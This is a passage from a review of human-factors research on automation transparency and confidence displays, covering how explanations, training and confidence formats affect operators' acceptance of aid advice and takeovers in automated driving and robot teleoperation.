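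A more recent experiment comes closer, because it counted how often people accepted correct and wrong advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 72 students steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions while an aid advised them. The students had learned the rule that a ship should normally pass behind the other vessel, which in these scenarios meant turning right. Sometimes a left turn was better, and in an earlier experiment with the same task people had often rejected correct advice to turn left. This time the aid took the rule into account, and the students knew that it did.

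They accepted 61% of correct left-turn advice, up from 48% in the earlier experiment, and 68% of all wrong advice, down from 85%. Both changes are improvements, and it makes sense that people would be less inclined to overrule an aid for failing to account for a rule if they knew it had done so.

However, the comparison is between separate experiments, and the aid's algorithm had changed along with the instructions. Each person received only four wrong recommendations. Pharmer and colleagues also report 63% acceptance of left-turn advice in the earlier experiment, perhaps for a different set of trials, and acceptance did not increase from that figure. Even with the explanation, the students accepted 72% of correct advice to turn and 68% of wrong advice, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

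In a second experiment, all 56 students received a similar explanation, and half also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. The confidence values did not significantly affect how much correct or wrong advice the students accepted.

### Reasons shown with each piece of advice

Most research on transparency concerns reasons shown alongside the advice, such as the bar graphs in the vehicle-selection task. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found generally favorable but uneven results. The benefits were clearest when people responded to an aid's proposals or supervised automation and could step in, and the results were weaker when people only monitored. Twelve of the experiments used participants who were not experts in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to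 176 people.

Three of the reviewed experiments, by Skraaning and Jamieson, are especially relevant because they used licensed nuclear plant operators. In one, operators who heard what equipment had failed and why rated their awareness of the situation higher than operators who heard only what had failed, or who heard nothing. This is some evidence that giving causes helps, although the causes concerned the plant's equipment and not errors by an aid. Van de Merwe and colleagues also suggest that this self-rating scale may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

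In another of these experiments, automation ran much of the plant, and some operators had extra displays showing what it was doing. Those operators detected fewer process deviations and verified less of the system information than the others. They may have watched the extra displays instead of watching the plant and cross-checking.

A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023), which Pharmer and colleagues summarize, found that transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed. It also found that transparency made people depend more on automation, which may explain part of the gain in accuracy. Gegoff and colleagues note that in some experiments transparency made people use advice less accurately, because they became too inclined to agree with it.

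Sometimes explanations have little effect. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) asked 128 people recruited online to find which of six ships on a screen was responding in a hostile way to their own ship's movements. An aid highlighted the likeliest ship, and half of the participants also saw a statement explaining the choice. The highlighting helped, but the statement had limited effects on every measure of performance. Patton and colleagues suggest that explanations can fail because people don't attend to them, especially when reading text competes with a difficult task. These participants already had to remember how all six ships had moved over several steps, and the statement appeared after each step.

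### Why reasons help more with correct advice

In the vehicle-selection experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the graphs made students accept more correct advice but hardly changed how much wrong advice they rejected. This could happen in at least two ways.

Confirming good advice from its reasons takes less work than finding the fault in bad advice. Suppose an aid gives six reasons for each recommendation, and one of them is faulty when the advice is wrong. An operator who has time to check three of the six, chosen at random, will accept all of the correct advice but find the fault in only half of the wrong advice. Finding it five times in six would require checking five reasons. The fault is even harder to notice if it is an omission, such as a thunderstorm the aid left out, because the operator has to compare the reasons with the map to discover it.

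Both good and bad reasons can also persuade operators, which shifts their bias toward agreeing with the aid. The table shows how this shift combines with a gain in sensitivity when the aid is right 75% of the time and the task has two possible answers.

| Effect of showing reasons | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
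| No reasons shown | 1.6 | −0.2 | 84% | 73% | 81% |
| Better judgment only | 2.0 | −0.2 | 88% | 79% | 86% |
| More agreement only | 1.6 | −0.4 | 88% | 66% | 83% |
| Both | 2.0 | −0.4 | 92% | 73% | 87% |

In the last row, the operator judges advice better but also agrees more readily, and so catches no more of the aid's errors than before. This is close to what happened with the vehicles. The last row is still the best result unless accepting wrong advice is much worse than rejecting correct advice, as in recovering from a tailplane stall. In that case, the second row is better. In the third row, accuracy rises by about two points even though the operator catches fewer of the aid's errors.

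### Showing what the aid may have got wrong

Reasons for a recommendation are also reasons to accept it. A display could instead show facts that help operators judge whether the recommendation is sound.

*Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* (Rovira, Cross and colleagues, 2014) tested a display of this kind in a simulated military task. Seventeen participants had to reassign reconnaissance assets quickly and replan their routes. They did this without an aid, with an aid that recommended a plan, or with an aid that also displayed the state of factors affecting its recommendation's reliability. The aid was right on 80% of trials, and the demands of the task varied.

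When the aid was right, participants covered significantly more of what they were supposed to observe than they did by hand. When it was wrong, their performance suffered, but the contextual display prevented some of the loss, as one would hope from a display that exposes an aid's weaknesses. The experiment was small, and the aid gave wrong advice on only one trial in five, so the size of the display's benefit is uncertain.

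It is also unclear whether participants used the contextual information to judge the aid. Facts about the mission might have helped them plan better even without the aid. Testing this would require a condition with the contextual information but no recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem about transparency research generally. They argue that experimenters have usually provided extra information together with a recommendation, so it may be better to give people the information alone and let them decide, which would avoid encouraging automation bias. Their own experiment with uninhabited vehicles varied the information and the recommendations separately.

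Contextual facts don't much help an operator who doesn't know how the aid uses them. The water operator has to know that the aid relies on past demand and see that today's demand is unusual. *The Effect of Information Analysis Automation Display Content on Human Judgment Performance* (Bass, Baumgart and Shepley, 2013) therefore considered displaying both the automation's strategy and the variability in its environment.

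### Letting people see the failures

Trainers can let people experience an aid's failures instead of describing them. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two approaches by having engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by calling up tank levels, gas flows and other readings, which each disappeared after ten seconds. They also had two smaller tasks to keep up with.

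All the students heard in training that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then missed two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback to make sure they noticed. For the rest, it handled all ten correctly. In the test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the 10th and 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th, which was the last.

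Eighty percent of the students who had only heard about failures did not respond in time to the aid's first miss, compared with 18% of those who had seen misses in training. The groups were small (the percentages imply 8 people out of 10 and 2 out of 11), but the difference is statistically significant. The students who had seen misses also monitored more while the aid was silent, calling up 19 readings a minute compared with 14.

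The difference had almost disappeared by the second miss. Of the students who had been warned but not shown failures, 22% overlooked it, compared with 18% of the others. They seem to have learned from a single miss during the test what they had not learned from the warning. In a real plant, that first miss could cause the accident that the training was supposed to prevent.

However, seeing the aid miss faults did not protect students from its wrong diagnosis. About three quarters of the students carried out the wrong repair, in nearly equal numbers from each group. On earlier faults, both groups had checked an average of about 60% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006). Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not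 monitor more closely while the aid was silent.

So the students learned to distrust the particular function they had seen fail. This is partly good, because an aid can have reliable alarms and unreliable diagnoses, and operators should treat the two differently. Foroughi and colleagues concluded instead that people tend to trust or distrust a system as a whole. The results may differ because the training made the failures of one function so obvious. The drawback of such specific distrust is that trainers have to demonstrate a failure of every function, and they can only demonstrate failures they already know about.

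More checking would have helped most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis. On the first nine faults, they had looked at 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who later rejected the diagnosis. But about a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at all the evidence they needed to prove it wrong and did not see what it meant. An explanation of how the aid confuses one fault with another might have helped these students more than another reminder to check.

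Trainers could combine the two methods by showing people a failure and then explaining its cause. To test whether the explanation adds anything, an experimenter could show every trainee the same failure, explain the cause to half of them, and later make the aid fail for the same reason under a condition new to both groups. The trainees should also receive correct advice under new conditions, because those who had merely become suspicious of unfamiliar conditions would reject the correct advice too.

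## Should confidence be shown as a number, a graph or a word?

A confidence value can fit into a single symbol, so it is quicker to read than an explanation. If the water aid has 80% confidence that a main has burst, its screen could show "80%", "8 in 10", a bar four fifths full, a colored light, the words "fairly sure" or a contented face. None of these contains more information than the number, and some contain less, so a format can help only by making the value quicker to read, easier to understand or harder to overlook.

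| Format | What people can read from it quickly | How they could misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage ("80%") | The exact value | As the aid's average accuracy, or as a score for the quality of its data |
| Frequency ("8 in 10") | That about two such reports in ten will be wrong | As a record of the aid's last ten reports |
| Bar or pie | A rough proportion | As showing no difference between high values such as 96% and 98% |
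| Trend line | Whether confidence is rising or falling | As a forecast |
| Color | Which of a few levels applies | As "danger" when red means "low confidence", or the reverse |
| Verbal category | Whether to be reassured or wary | By putting the boundary between two categories in the wrong place |
| Face | Good or bad | As a comment on how events are going |
| Faded or blurred icon | Which objects on a map are uncertain | As an object that is distant or unimportant |

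The right-hand column lists mistakes that a reader could make, not measured error rates. Much of the middle column comes from Price's review of research on graphs. Bars suit comparisons, pies suit proportions, lines suit trends, and a plain number is best when someone needs one exact value. A bar or pie with the number printed on it generally works better than the graph alone. But people in such studies only had to read the graph, whereas an operator also has to decide whether to dig up a street.

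Colors are especially easy to misread as their opposite. In the radar experiment by Spain and Bliss, the bar for 75% confidence was red and the bar for 25% was yellow, because a target meant danger. Someone who took red as a warning about the aid would have trusted it least when its confidence was highest. The water aid has the same problem, since red on a confident report of a burst could be taken to mean that the report is unreliable.

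Pictures can also change how people respond without giving them any new information. Price cites an experiment in which people trusted a diabetes aid more when it came with a picture of a smiling doctor. Stone (2003) describes experiments on a toothpaste that cut the risk of gum disease from 30 in 5,000 to 15 in 5,000. People would pay more for it when they saw the 30 and the 15 as stick figures, asterisks or bars than when they read them as numbers. The drawings probably drew attention to how the risk halved and away from the thousands of people who stay healthy either way. A confidence display could have a similar effect, because bars for a 4% and a 2% chance of error differ by a factor of two, while bars for the equivalent 96% and 98% confidence look almost the same.

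### Five ways to help people choose a drug plan

Price's second experiment compared formats in a common consumer decision. One hundred adults aged 18 to 27 chose prescription drug plans from a table of 15. Each problem set three criteria, such as the most gap coverage, a monthly premium under $325 and the lowest deductible, and only one plan met all three. An aid recommended a plan, and participants had 45 seconds to agree, disagree, or "peek" at four other possible answers before deciding. After each problem they rated their trust in the aid and learned whether they had been right.

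Four groups of 20 each saw the aid's confidence in its recommendation in a different format: a number, a pie chart with the number, a scale of verbal categories from good to bad with the number, or a simple drawn face without the number. A fifth group saw no confidence information. Price chose the pie chart over a bar or a color after an earlier test of how quickly people read each display while playing a block game.

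Each participant solved 30 problems with each of two versions of the aid. In the coupled version, recommendations shown with 25%, 50% or 75% confidence were right that percentage of the time. The uncoupled version displayed the same three values, but its recommendations were right 67% of the time at each. Participants were told only that both versions were mostly reliable.

The type of display had no significant effect on trust ratings, agreement with the aid, accuracy or decision time. Price had expected the faces and the verbal categories to work best, because people react with little effort to a facial expression or a judgment of good and bad.

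The table shows how readily people agreed, on a scale where 1 means disagreeing at once, 2 means peeking and then disagreeing, 3 means peeking and then agreeing, and 4 means agreeing at once. The group with no display worked on the same problems without seeing the confidence values.

| Aid and group | 25% confidence | 50% confidence | 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled, four display groups | 2.10 | 2.62 | 3.15 |
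| Coupled, no display | 2.19 | 2.49 | 2.94 |
| Uncoupled, four display groups | 2.64 | 3.38 | 3.13 |
| Uncoupled, no display | 2.78 | 3.54 | 2.99 |

With the coupled aid, people who saw no confidence values still agreed more with the recommendations as they became more reliable, and the increase was nearly as large as for people who saw the values. All the evidence was on the screen, and checking one recommended plan against three criteria is much quicker than finding the best of 15, so they could often tell for themselves that a recommendation was wrong.

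The displays affected people's reported trust in the aid more clearly than their accuracy. In the display groups, trust in the coupled aid rose from 3.7 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale as confidence rose from 25% to 75%. In the group without a display, trust did not change significantly. Accuracy averaged about 74.5% across the coupled and uncoupled aids, with or without a display. The display groups chose the right plan about 71% of the time with the coupled aid and 78% with the uncoupled one, compared with 69% and 80% for the group without a display.

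The displays may have helped, but the evidence is weak. Agreement followed the coupled aid's reliability a little more closely in the groups with a display (correlations of 0.28 to 0.32) than in the group without one (0.21), but the differences among the five groups were not significant.

### A tie between formats can mean two things

The results from the group without a display make it more likely that none of the four displays had much effect. If Price had tested only the four displays, and only with the coupled aid, trust, agreement and accuracy would all have risen with confidence by similar amounts in every format, and all four formats would have seemed to work. Price therefore argues that researchers should test any confidence display against no display before designers build one.

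This seems right, and the results for the uncoupled aid also support it. That aid was equally reliable at all three confidence levels, and people without a display had no way to tell the levels apart, but they agreed with it much more readily on the "50%" problems. The most likely cause is the problems themselves, perhaps because some wrong recommendations were harder to spot. Price attributes the same jump in the display groups to confusion about what a 50% value meant, which is hard to believe because people who never saw the value behaved the same way.

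Price adds that earlier studies of system confidence lacked such a control. This is a fair criticism of Spain and Bliss, but less so of the icing experiment, where one group worked without the changing confidence value. A better control would give people the aid's overall reliability, since an employer can usually provide that figure easily.

The drug-plan result probably doesn't extend to every task. People chose the right plan 59% of the time even when the aid was right only 25% of the time, so they depended on it much less than someone with one second to look at a radar image. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a difference of several percentage points between formats.

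### Words, numbers and blurred icons

Ann Bisantz and colleagues have compared formats in several simulated tasks. In *Displaying uncertainty* (2005), participants bought stocks using estimates of how likely each was to be profitable, shown as blurred and colored icons, phrases, numbers or combinations of these. The researchers also varied how finely each display divided the probability scale.

Format made little difference, but people did better with finer scales. A finer scale can't help someone who ignores the display, so the similar results across formats suggest that all of them worked here. Varying the amount of information can therefore partly replace a control group. Bartlett and McCarley also found little difference between formats with the colored dots, but in that case people seem to have made poor use of all of them.

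Another experiment in *Displaying uncertainty* tested whether people agree on what a blurred icon or a phrase means. Participants indicated how well each one fitted different probabilities, which produces a curve called a membership function. The curves were very similar across people and formats, and they closely matched the meanings the researchers intended. Vague category boundaries may therefore be less of a problem than expected, at least for carefully chosen icons and phrases.

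Numbers may be unnecessary on a crowded map. In *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task* (2002), Finger and Bisantz asked participants to decide whether contacts on a simulated radar screen were hostile or friendly. Participants who saw only degraded (blurred) icons did better on some measures than those who saw probabilities, with or without degraded icons, and equally well on the others. Kirschenbaum, Schunn and Trickett (2014) point out that the radar task and its display were both spatial, as in an earlier task of locating a submarine. If this match explains the result, degraded icons may be less useful for judging time, such as when a ship will arrive.

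Bisantz, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, used a game in which participants defended a city against missiles while trying to spare birds and planes. Some participants saw solid icons showing each object's most likely identity, and others saw icons whose transparency showed the uncertainty. Adding a numerical probability to the icons had little effect on performance. Participants performed best when they could switch between the kinds of icon.

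Participants who could see the probabilities, shown either as transparency or as numbers, shot at objects that were farther from the city and less likely to be missiles. This is a shift in bias toward firing. It makes sense if letting a missile through is much worse than shooting down a plane, but it would be dangerous in an air defense crew watching a busy civilian route.

The position of the information may matter as well as its form. In 2011, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested this in a simulated combat task, where an aid identified soldiers as friends or possible enemies. The display showed the aid's reliability either as part of the symbol for the target's identity or separately. People relied on the aid more appropriately with the integrated display. A soldier in a hurry should find it easier to combine two pieces of information if both are in the same place.

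### Percentages or frequencies?

Frequencies help most when people would otherwise have to calculate a probability themselves. With the pressure alarm, for instance, they would have to work out from a 90% hit rate what share of alarms are genuine. An aid that displays its confidence has already done this calculation, so changing "67%" to "2 in 3" alters only the wording, and there is less reason to expect a benefit.

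Schuler compared the two formats by having 78 students do the threat-detection and tracking tasks described earlier. The aid was correct 67% of the time when it raised an alarm and 75% of the time when it didn't. One group learned these predictive values in advance, another learned them as frequencies, and a third had to learn from experience.

The frequency group was quicker to trust the aid's silence. In the first 25 trials, it accepted 48% of silences without checking, compared with 29% for the group with predictive values and 28% for the group with no information. By the last 25 trials, the figures were 54%, 51% and 42%, respectively. Averaged over the experiment, these differences were not significant, nor did total performance differ between the groups.

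Schuler also counted the students who almost always accepted silence without checking. In the last 25 trials, 10 of the 26 students in the frequency group did this, compared with 5 in the group given predictive values and 4 in the group given no information. Schuler reports that frequencies had a significant effect on this strategy, but the published result matches a calculation that pools all four quarters of the experiment and so counts each student four times. In the last quarter alone, chance would produce differences this large about 12% of the time. Even if the effect is real, it is not clearly an improvement, because a threat was present in one of every four silences.

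### How many levels should the scale have?

Coarse categories can hide or exaggerate a difference, as a recent customer service experiment illustrates. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026), 104 people chose replies to ten customer emails about Wi-Fi adapters. For each email, an AI system ranked eight prepared replies, and the top-ranked reply was wrong for two of the ten emails. One group saw a decimal score beside each reply, and the other saw a traffic light.

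For one email, the two leading replies scored 0.50 and 0.24, which the traffic lights showed as yellow and red. Of the people shown scores, 96% sent the right reply, compared with 84% of those shown lights. For another email, the leading replies scored 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. This time, 66% of the people shown scores sent the right reply, compared with 88% of those shown lights. The paper is inconsistent about which emails the AI got wrong, but it explains these results as if the top-scoring reply was wrong both times. On that reading, the red light made the correct, second-ranked reply to the first email look worse than it was, and the two yellow lights encouraged people to consider both replies to the other email.

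The second case is a poor argument for traffic lights. If the scores are calibrated, a reply that scores 0.57 is right more often than one that scores 0.43, so hiding the difference will usually do harm. Hiding it helped here because this email was an exception. The evidence is also thin. The researchers compared the groups on nine emails separately, and none of the differences would be statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests. The study also had no group without a confidence display.

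Under the earlier rule for when to check advice, a coarse confidence scale can increase losses. Suppose the aid's confidence is calibrated and takes the values 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% equally often. A check catches 80% of errors, an uncaught error causes a loss of 100, and the operator knows the average reliability of the advice under each label.

| What the operator sees | Total cost per 100 cases if a check costs 10 | Total cost per 100 cases if a check costs 25 |
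|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability only (75%) | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Two labels, with the boundary at 70% | 1,500 | 2,220 |
| Two labels, with the boundary at 90% | 1,380 | 2,500 |
| The exact value | 1,380 | 2,220 |

Two confidence labels, such as "high" and "low", are as useful as the exact value if the boundary between them is where the operator's decision should change. Otherwise, they are no more useful than the automation's overall reliability figure. The right boundary depends on how much a check would interfere with the operator's other work. Because a check interferes more when the operator is busy, a designer can't always set the boundary in advance, but an exact value lets the operator adjust it.

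Fine scales have their own drawbacks. In the Air Force experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people took longer to decide with percentages than with three categories. A designer also needs a lot of data to justify the extra digits, since 100 pieces of advice are far too few to distinguish 89% accuracy from 91%.

### The latest value or its history?

A trend line is useful only if successive cases are connected. The customer emails were separate problems, so a line joining the AI's confidence in each would show no meaningful trend. But ice building up on an aircraft is one developing situation, so a fall in confidence from 90% to 70% could warn the pilot that the aid may soon be useless.

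Earlier confidence values should not usually affect whether the pilot accepts the aid's current advice. If the aid has already taken its earlier readings into account, 70% confidence means the same whether it has risen from 50% or fallen from 90%. A pilot who trusts the advice less because confidence is falling counts the same evidence twice. The trend is more useful for deciding what to do next, such as whether to leave icing conditions while the advice is still fairly reliable. The icing experiment can't settle whether to show the current value or the trend, because its display combined them.

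### A display for the water aid

A designer at the water utility could reasonably start with a percentage next to each report, in steps of five or ten points. The stock-buying experiment gives some support for steps that small, and the combat experiment gives some support for putting the number next to the report. The reason to prefer a number to a bar comes from general knowledge of graphs, since the operator needs one value and has nothing to compare it with. If the reports appear on a map of the pipes, faded icons are a tested alternative.

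It would be sensible to reserve color for the urgency of the event to avoid confusion, although this advice doesn't come from an experiment. The drug-plan experiment doesn't support adding a face.

Words may be better for explaining why confidence is low than for expressing how low it is. In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, Marusich, Files and colleagues describe a scheme that sorts uncertainty into categories such as incomplete, inconsistent and imprecise information, and links each to its source. This is a position paper, so the benefit to operators remains to be tested. But a display reading "55%, one sensor not reporting" would at least give the water operator something to check.

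## Do uncertainty displays help drivers and robot operators take over in time?

The water operator has time to read a confidence value because no one digs up the street until a crew is sent. A self-steering car is already acting, and it continues, right or wrong, unless the driver intervenes. The driver has to notice that the automation is becoming less reliable, work out what the surrounding traffic is doing, and take control before a failure does harm.

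Most of the driving research concerns cars that let the driver do something else while the car drives, but require the driver to take over on request. The request is a sound, a visual warning or both. Before the request, an uncertainty display shows that the automation has become more likely to need help.

Researchers judge takeovers partly by takeover time, which runs from the request to the driver's first use of the steering wheel or pedals. They also measure time to collision, the number of seconds until the car would hit something if nothing changed. Its lowest value during the takeover shows how close the driver came to a crash. A driver can have a short takeover time and still come close to a crash, for example by grabbing the wheel at once and swerving into the next lane without looking.

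### An uncertain face and seven bars

In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013), people did other tasks in a simulator while a highly automated system drove. Only one of two groups saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain. Each driver experienced automation of both high and low reliability. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) describe the symbol in *Automation Transparency* as a schematic uncertain face in the instrument cluster behind the steering wheel.

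When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision. They also seemed more aware of the situation and knew more about the automation's fallibility, yet they rated it as more trustworthy and acceptable. Higher average trust isn't necessarily better calibrated, but the result counts against the worry that drivers will reject a car that displays its uncertainty.

Also in 2013, Helldin, Falkman, Riveiro and Davidsson used a finer scale of seven bars, each representing one level of uncertainty. Kunze and colleagues report that drivers in this study who had the bars spent longer looking away from the road and working on other tasks than drivers without them, but still took over faster. This is the most attractive claim for uncertainty displays because drivers would get both more free time and safer takeovers.

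### A heartbeat that sped up in fog

Kunze and colleagues tested uncertainty displays with 34 drivers and a wider set of measurements. Each driver spent 20 minutes in a simulated car that drove itself at 70 miles an hour on a two-lane British motorway, while searching for targets on a tablet attached to the center console. Fog varied visibility between about 1,000 and 90 meters. The researchers chose fog because its droplets scatter the pulses from a car's laser sensors, and because novices could easily recognize it as a reason for uncertainty.

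Half of the drivers saw a stylized beating heart and its rate on the instrument cluster. The rate rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog, and the screen flashed red for half a second at each increase. The automation failed only once, in the thickest fog, with a stopped vehicle ahead and another vehicle passing on the right. Both groups received a takeover request seven seconds before the car would have crashed.

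| | With the heartbeat display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Takeover time | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Questions about the traffic answered correctly | 68% | 49% |
| Effort rating (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 3.7 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in takeover time. The evidence from the traffic questions is a little weaker than the published test suggests, because the test treats each driver's four answers as independent. The researchers asked these questions midway through the drive, after freezing the simulation in a situation like the later emergency but without the stopped vehicle.

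Drivers with the display kept about 1.1 seconds more margin, although they touched the controls only about 0.3 seconds sooner. So roughly three quarters of the gain came from what they did after touching the controls. They had to avoid the stopped vehicle without hitting the one beside them, and someone who has been watching the road can decide more quickly whether to brake or swerve. Their gentler steering fits this explanation.

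Kunze and colleagues used eye tracking to compare where drivers looked during 40 seconds of clear air and during the 40 seconds of thick fog just before the takeover request. In the fog, the share of time that drivers with the uncertainty display spent looking at the tablet fell by about 22 percentage points, and the share they spent looking at the road rose by about as much. Drivers without the display divided their attention the same way in both periods, although they could see the fog just as well.

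Trust followed the same pattern. Based on the fitted statistical model, drivers with the display trusted the automation about 48 points less, on a scale of 0 to 100, in the thickest fog than in clear air. Without the display, the difference was about 2 points. Drivers without it apparently did not connect the fog with the automation's reliability.

Telling drivers beforehand that fog impairs the sensors might have achieved some of the same benefit. All the drivers knew that automated driving could fail, but a third group, told about this effect of fog and given no display, would show whether drivers need a changing value at all. The red flash also works as an alert, and an alert without any graded value might have drawn drivers' eyes back to the road too.

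Every driver also experienced the events in the same order, with the worst conditions at the end. Kunze and colleagues chose this order to give complacency time to develop, and they staged only one failure because frequent takeovers would be unrealistic. But the drivers had just completed 30 to 40 minutes of practice that included several emergencies, so they were probably more alert than someone on an ordinary commute.

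### Can drivers look away while confidence is high?

Helldin and colleagues' result suggests that they can, but drivers with the heartbeat display hardly took advantage of this. Even when the display showed the lowest uncertainty, they completed fewer search tasks than drivers without it. According to the fitted model, they also made about ten more glances a minute at the road, instruments and display combined in clear air, and about 23 more in thick fog.

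Many of the extra glances went to the display rather than the road. Drivers spent 12% of their looking time on the display over the 80 seconds before the takeover request. They particularly disliked having to keep checking it for changes, and they may not keep up that effort for months if the car performs well. Kunze and colleagues cite work by Large and colleagues (2017) in which people who monitored a visual uncertainty display for a long time missed changes in it.

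The constant checking seems to come more from the display's form than from the information it shows. Kunze's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (2019), compared the heartbeat with a peripheral display, which drivers can take in without looking straight at it. The peripheral display reduced monitoring glances and perceived effort while keeping the benefits for driving performance and trust. Such a display is more likely to give drivers the free time that Helldin and colleagues reported.

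Whether drivers can use that time safely depends on what happens when the automation fails while the display still shows high confidence. Kunze and colleagues' experiment didn't test this, because its only failure came at maximum displayed uncertainty and with an alarm. The benefits found by Beller and colleagues and by Helldin and colleagues would be evidence of safety in this case only if the automation in their studies sometimes failed without any sign from the display.

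Suppose an obstacle comes into view seven seconds before impact, the car issues no takeover request, and the driver needs four seconds to understand the scene and respond. The driver then has to look up within three seconds. A driver who looks away for six seconds at a time, with only brief looks at the road in between, will look up in time in about half of such cases. If high displayed confidence encourages the same driver to look away for ten seconds at a time, the share falls to 30%. Suppose also that the driver handles 95% of the failures that follow a visible drop in confidence.

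| Failures preceded by a drop in displayed confidence | Handled in time with the display | Handled in time without it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 50% |
| 60% | 69% | 50% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% |
| None | 30% | 50% |

In this example, the display does more harm than good if it warns of fewer than about three in ten failures. An experiment in which the display warns of every failure tests only the case in the first row, so it will show a large benefit even for a display that would be dangerous on the road. The display can do less harm if drivers do not look away for longer when confidence is high, as with the heartbeat.

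Automation can plausibly fail without warning. Kunze and colleagues modeled their emergency on real crashes in which automated cars ran into stopped vehicles. If a car's software doesn't detect a stopped vehicle, its confidence may not drop, especially in clear weather. In the simulator, the fog provided a warning that drivers might not get before a real crash of this kind.

### When no alarm asks the operator to take over

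Every driver in the heartbeat experiment eventually heard an alarm. Remote robot operators often have to decide for themselves when to take over, which is a harder test of a confidence display.

An experiment without an uncertainty display shows how operators behave when they learn about failures only after they happen. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues analyzed data from people who guided a real robot through a slalom course while doing a second task. At set places, the robot's autonomous mode became unreliable and made wrong turns. After each wrong turn, an audio message gave the total so far and the penalty.

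In the three conditions where reliability changed, operators switched between autonomy levels 400 times, but only 39 of these switches were responses to a warning. Among operators who responded to warnings, those who let more accumulate also reacted more slowly to the latest one. These operators trusted the robot less but used full autonomy more. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that they could not tell the robot's mistakes from their own and therefore chose the easier mode.

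In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, the same research group (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) then added an indicator that showed operators whether the robot's current confidence was high, neutral or low. The operators had to follow the correct path, avoid hitting objects, finish quickly and complete secondary tasks, and their pay depended on how well they did.

In a later talk, *Designing Robots for Humans*, Holly Yanco, one of the researchers, says that operators with the indicator divided control between themselves and the robot more effectively. They also switched modes more often and had a higher workload, but their trust did not differ from that of operators without the indicator. Yanco recommends showing feedback only when the robot is failing.

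That recommendation would reduce the work of watching the indicator, but it makes the absence of a warning a sign that all is well. An operator who relies on that sign is exposed to the same unannounced failures as a driver who looks away.

The comparison between the groups is also fairly weak because the 16 operators with the indicator had a mean age of 22, while the 12 without it had a mean age of 37. Younger people may switch modes more readily or be more used to controlling vehicles on a screen, so the indicator may not have caused all of the difference. The project's report, which Grantome reposted, also differs from Yanco's summary in listing improved trust as a possible effect of status feedback.

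Desai and colleagues concluded that the feedback changed how operators allocated control, independently of any effect on trust. Wolff (2022) found almost the reverse in a master's thesis on search and rescue, where a robot's stated confidence raised people's trust but had no clear relationship with how much they relied on the robot. Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for observing whether people take control at the right time.

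*‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (2022), by Conlon and colleagues, reports a more favorable result from an online experiment. Receiving a robot's assessment of its own proficiency at a navigation task helped people understand when to rely on the robot, which improved their choice of autonomy level and their performance.

### A health bar for a robot

A small pilot study measured more directly whether operators took control at the right times. In *Robot Health Indicator*, Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023) tested a display modelled on the health bar in video games. Eight people guided a simulated robot through disaster scenes with obstacles, rough ground and sensor noise, once with the bar and once without. They could let the robot navigate or steer it with a joystick. They also judged whether pairs of three-dimensional objects were the same throughout the task.

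The bar was green when the robot's estimated health was above 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1, amber from 0.5 to 0.7, and red below 0.5. This estimate describes how much the surroundings are impairing the robot, so it is not quite a probability of failure. But the experimenters told operators that a robot in lower health was more likely to fail.

With the bar, operators steered manually for 65% of the time that the robot's health was below 0.7, compared with 45% without it. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that they steered a healthy robot only slightly more, about 24% of the time compared with 21%. So the bar seems to have helped them choose when to take control, not just made them more willing to do so. In signal detection terms, this resembles a rise in sensitivity without much change in bias.

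The robot also spent less time in poor health with the bar, 62% of the run compared with 78%, but this difference was not statistically significant with eight people. Completion time was almost identical. Accuracy on the object task fell from 95% to 90%, while workload ratings did not change significantly. Ramesh and colleagues think the bar gave operators one more thing to look at.

A more basic problem is that the researchers used one arena for the runs with the bar and another for the runs without it. Differences between the arenas could have affected how often people took control and how much attention they had left. Swapping the arenas for half the participants would have removed this doubt.

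One operator said that without the bar, they had to think actively to detect when the robot needed help. Three operators felt that the colors sometimes did not match the robot's state. One of the three found red and green helpful for choosing a mode but did not know what to do about amber.

The confusion about amber makes sense because this operator had only two modes to choose from, and neither corresponded to a middle level. A driver can respond to a middle level by watching the road more closely without taking the wheel. The drivers with the heartbeat display seem to have done this, as their trust and their tablet work fell gradually as the fog thickened.

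## Does a confidence display add to the work of monitoring?

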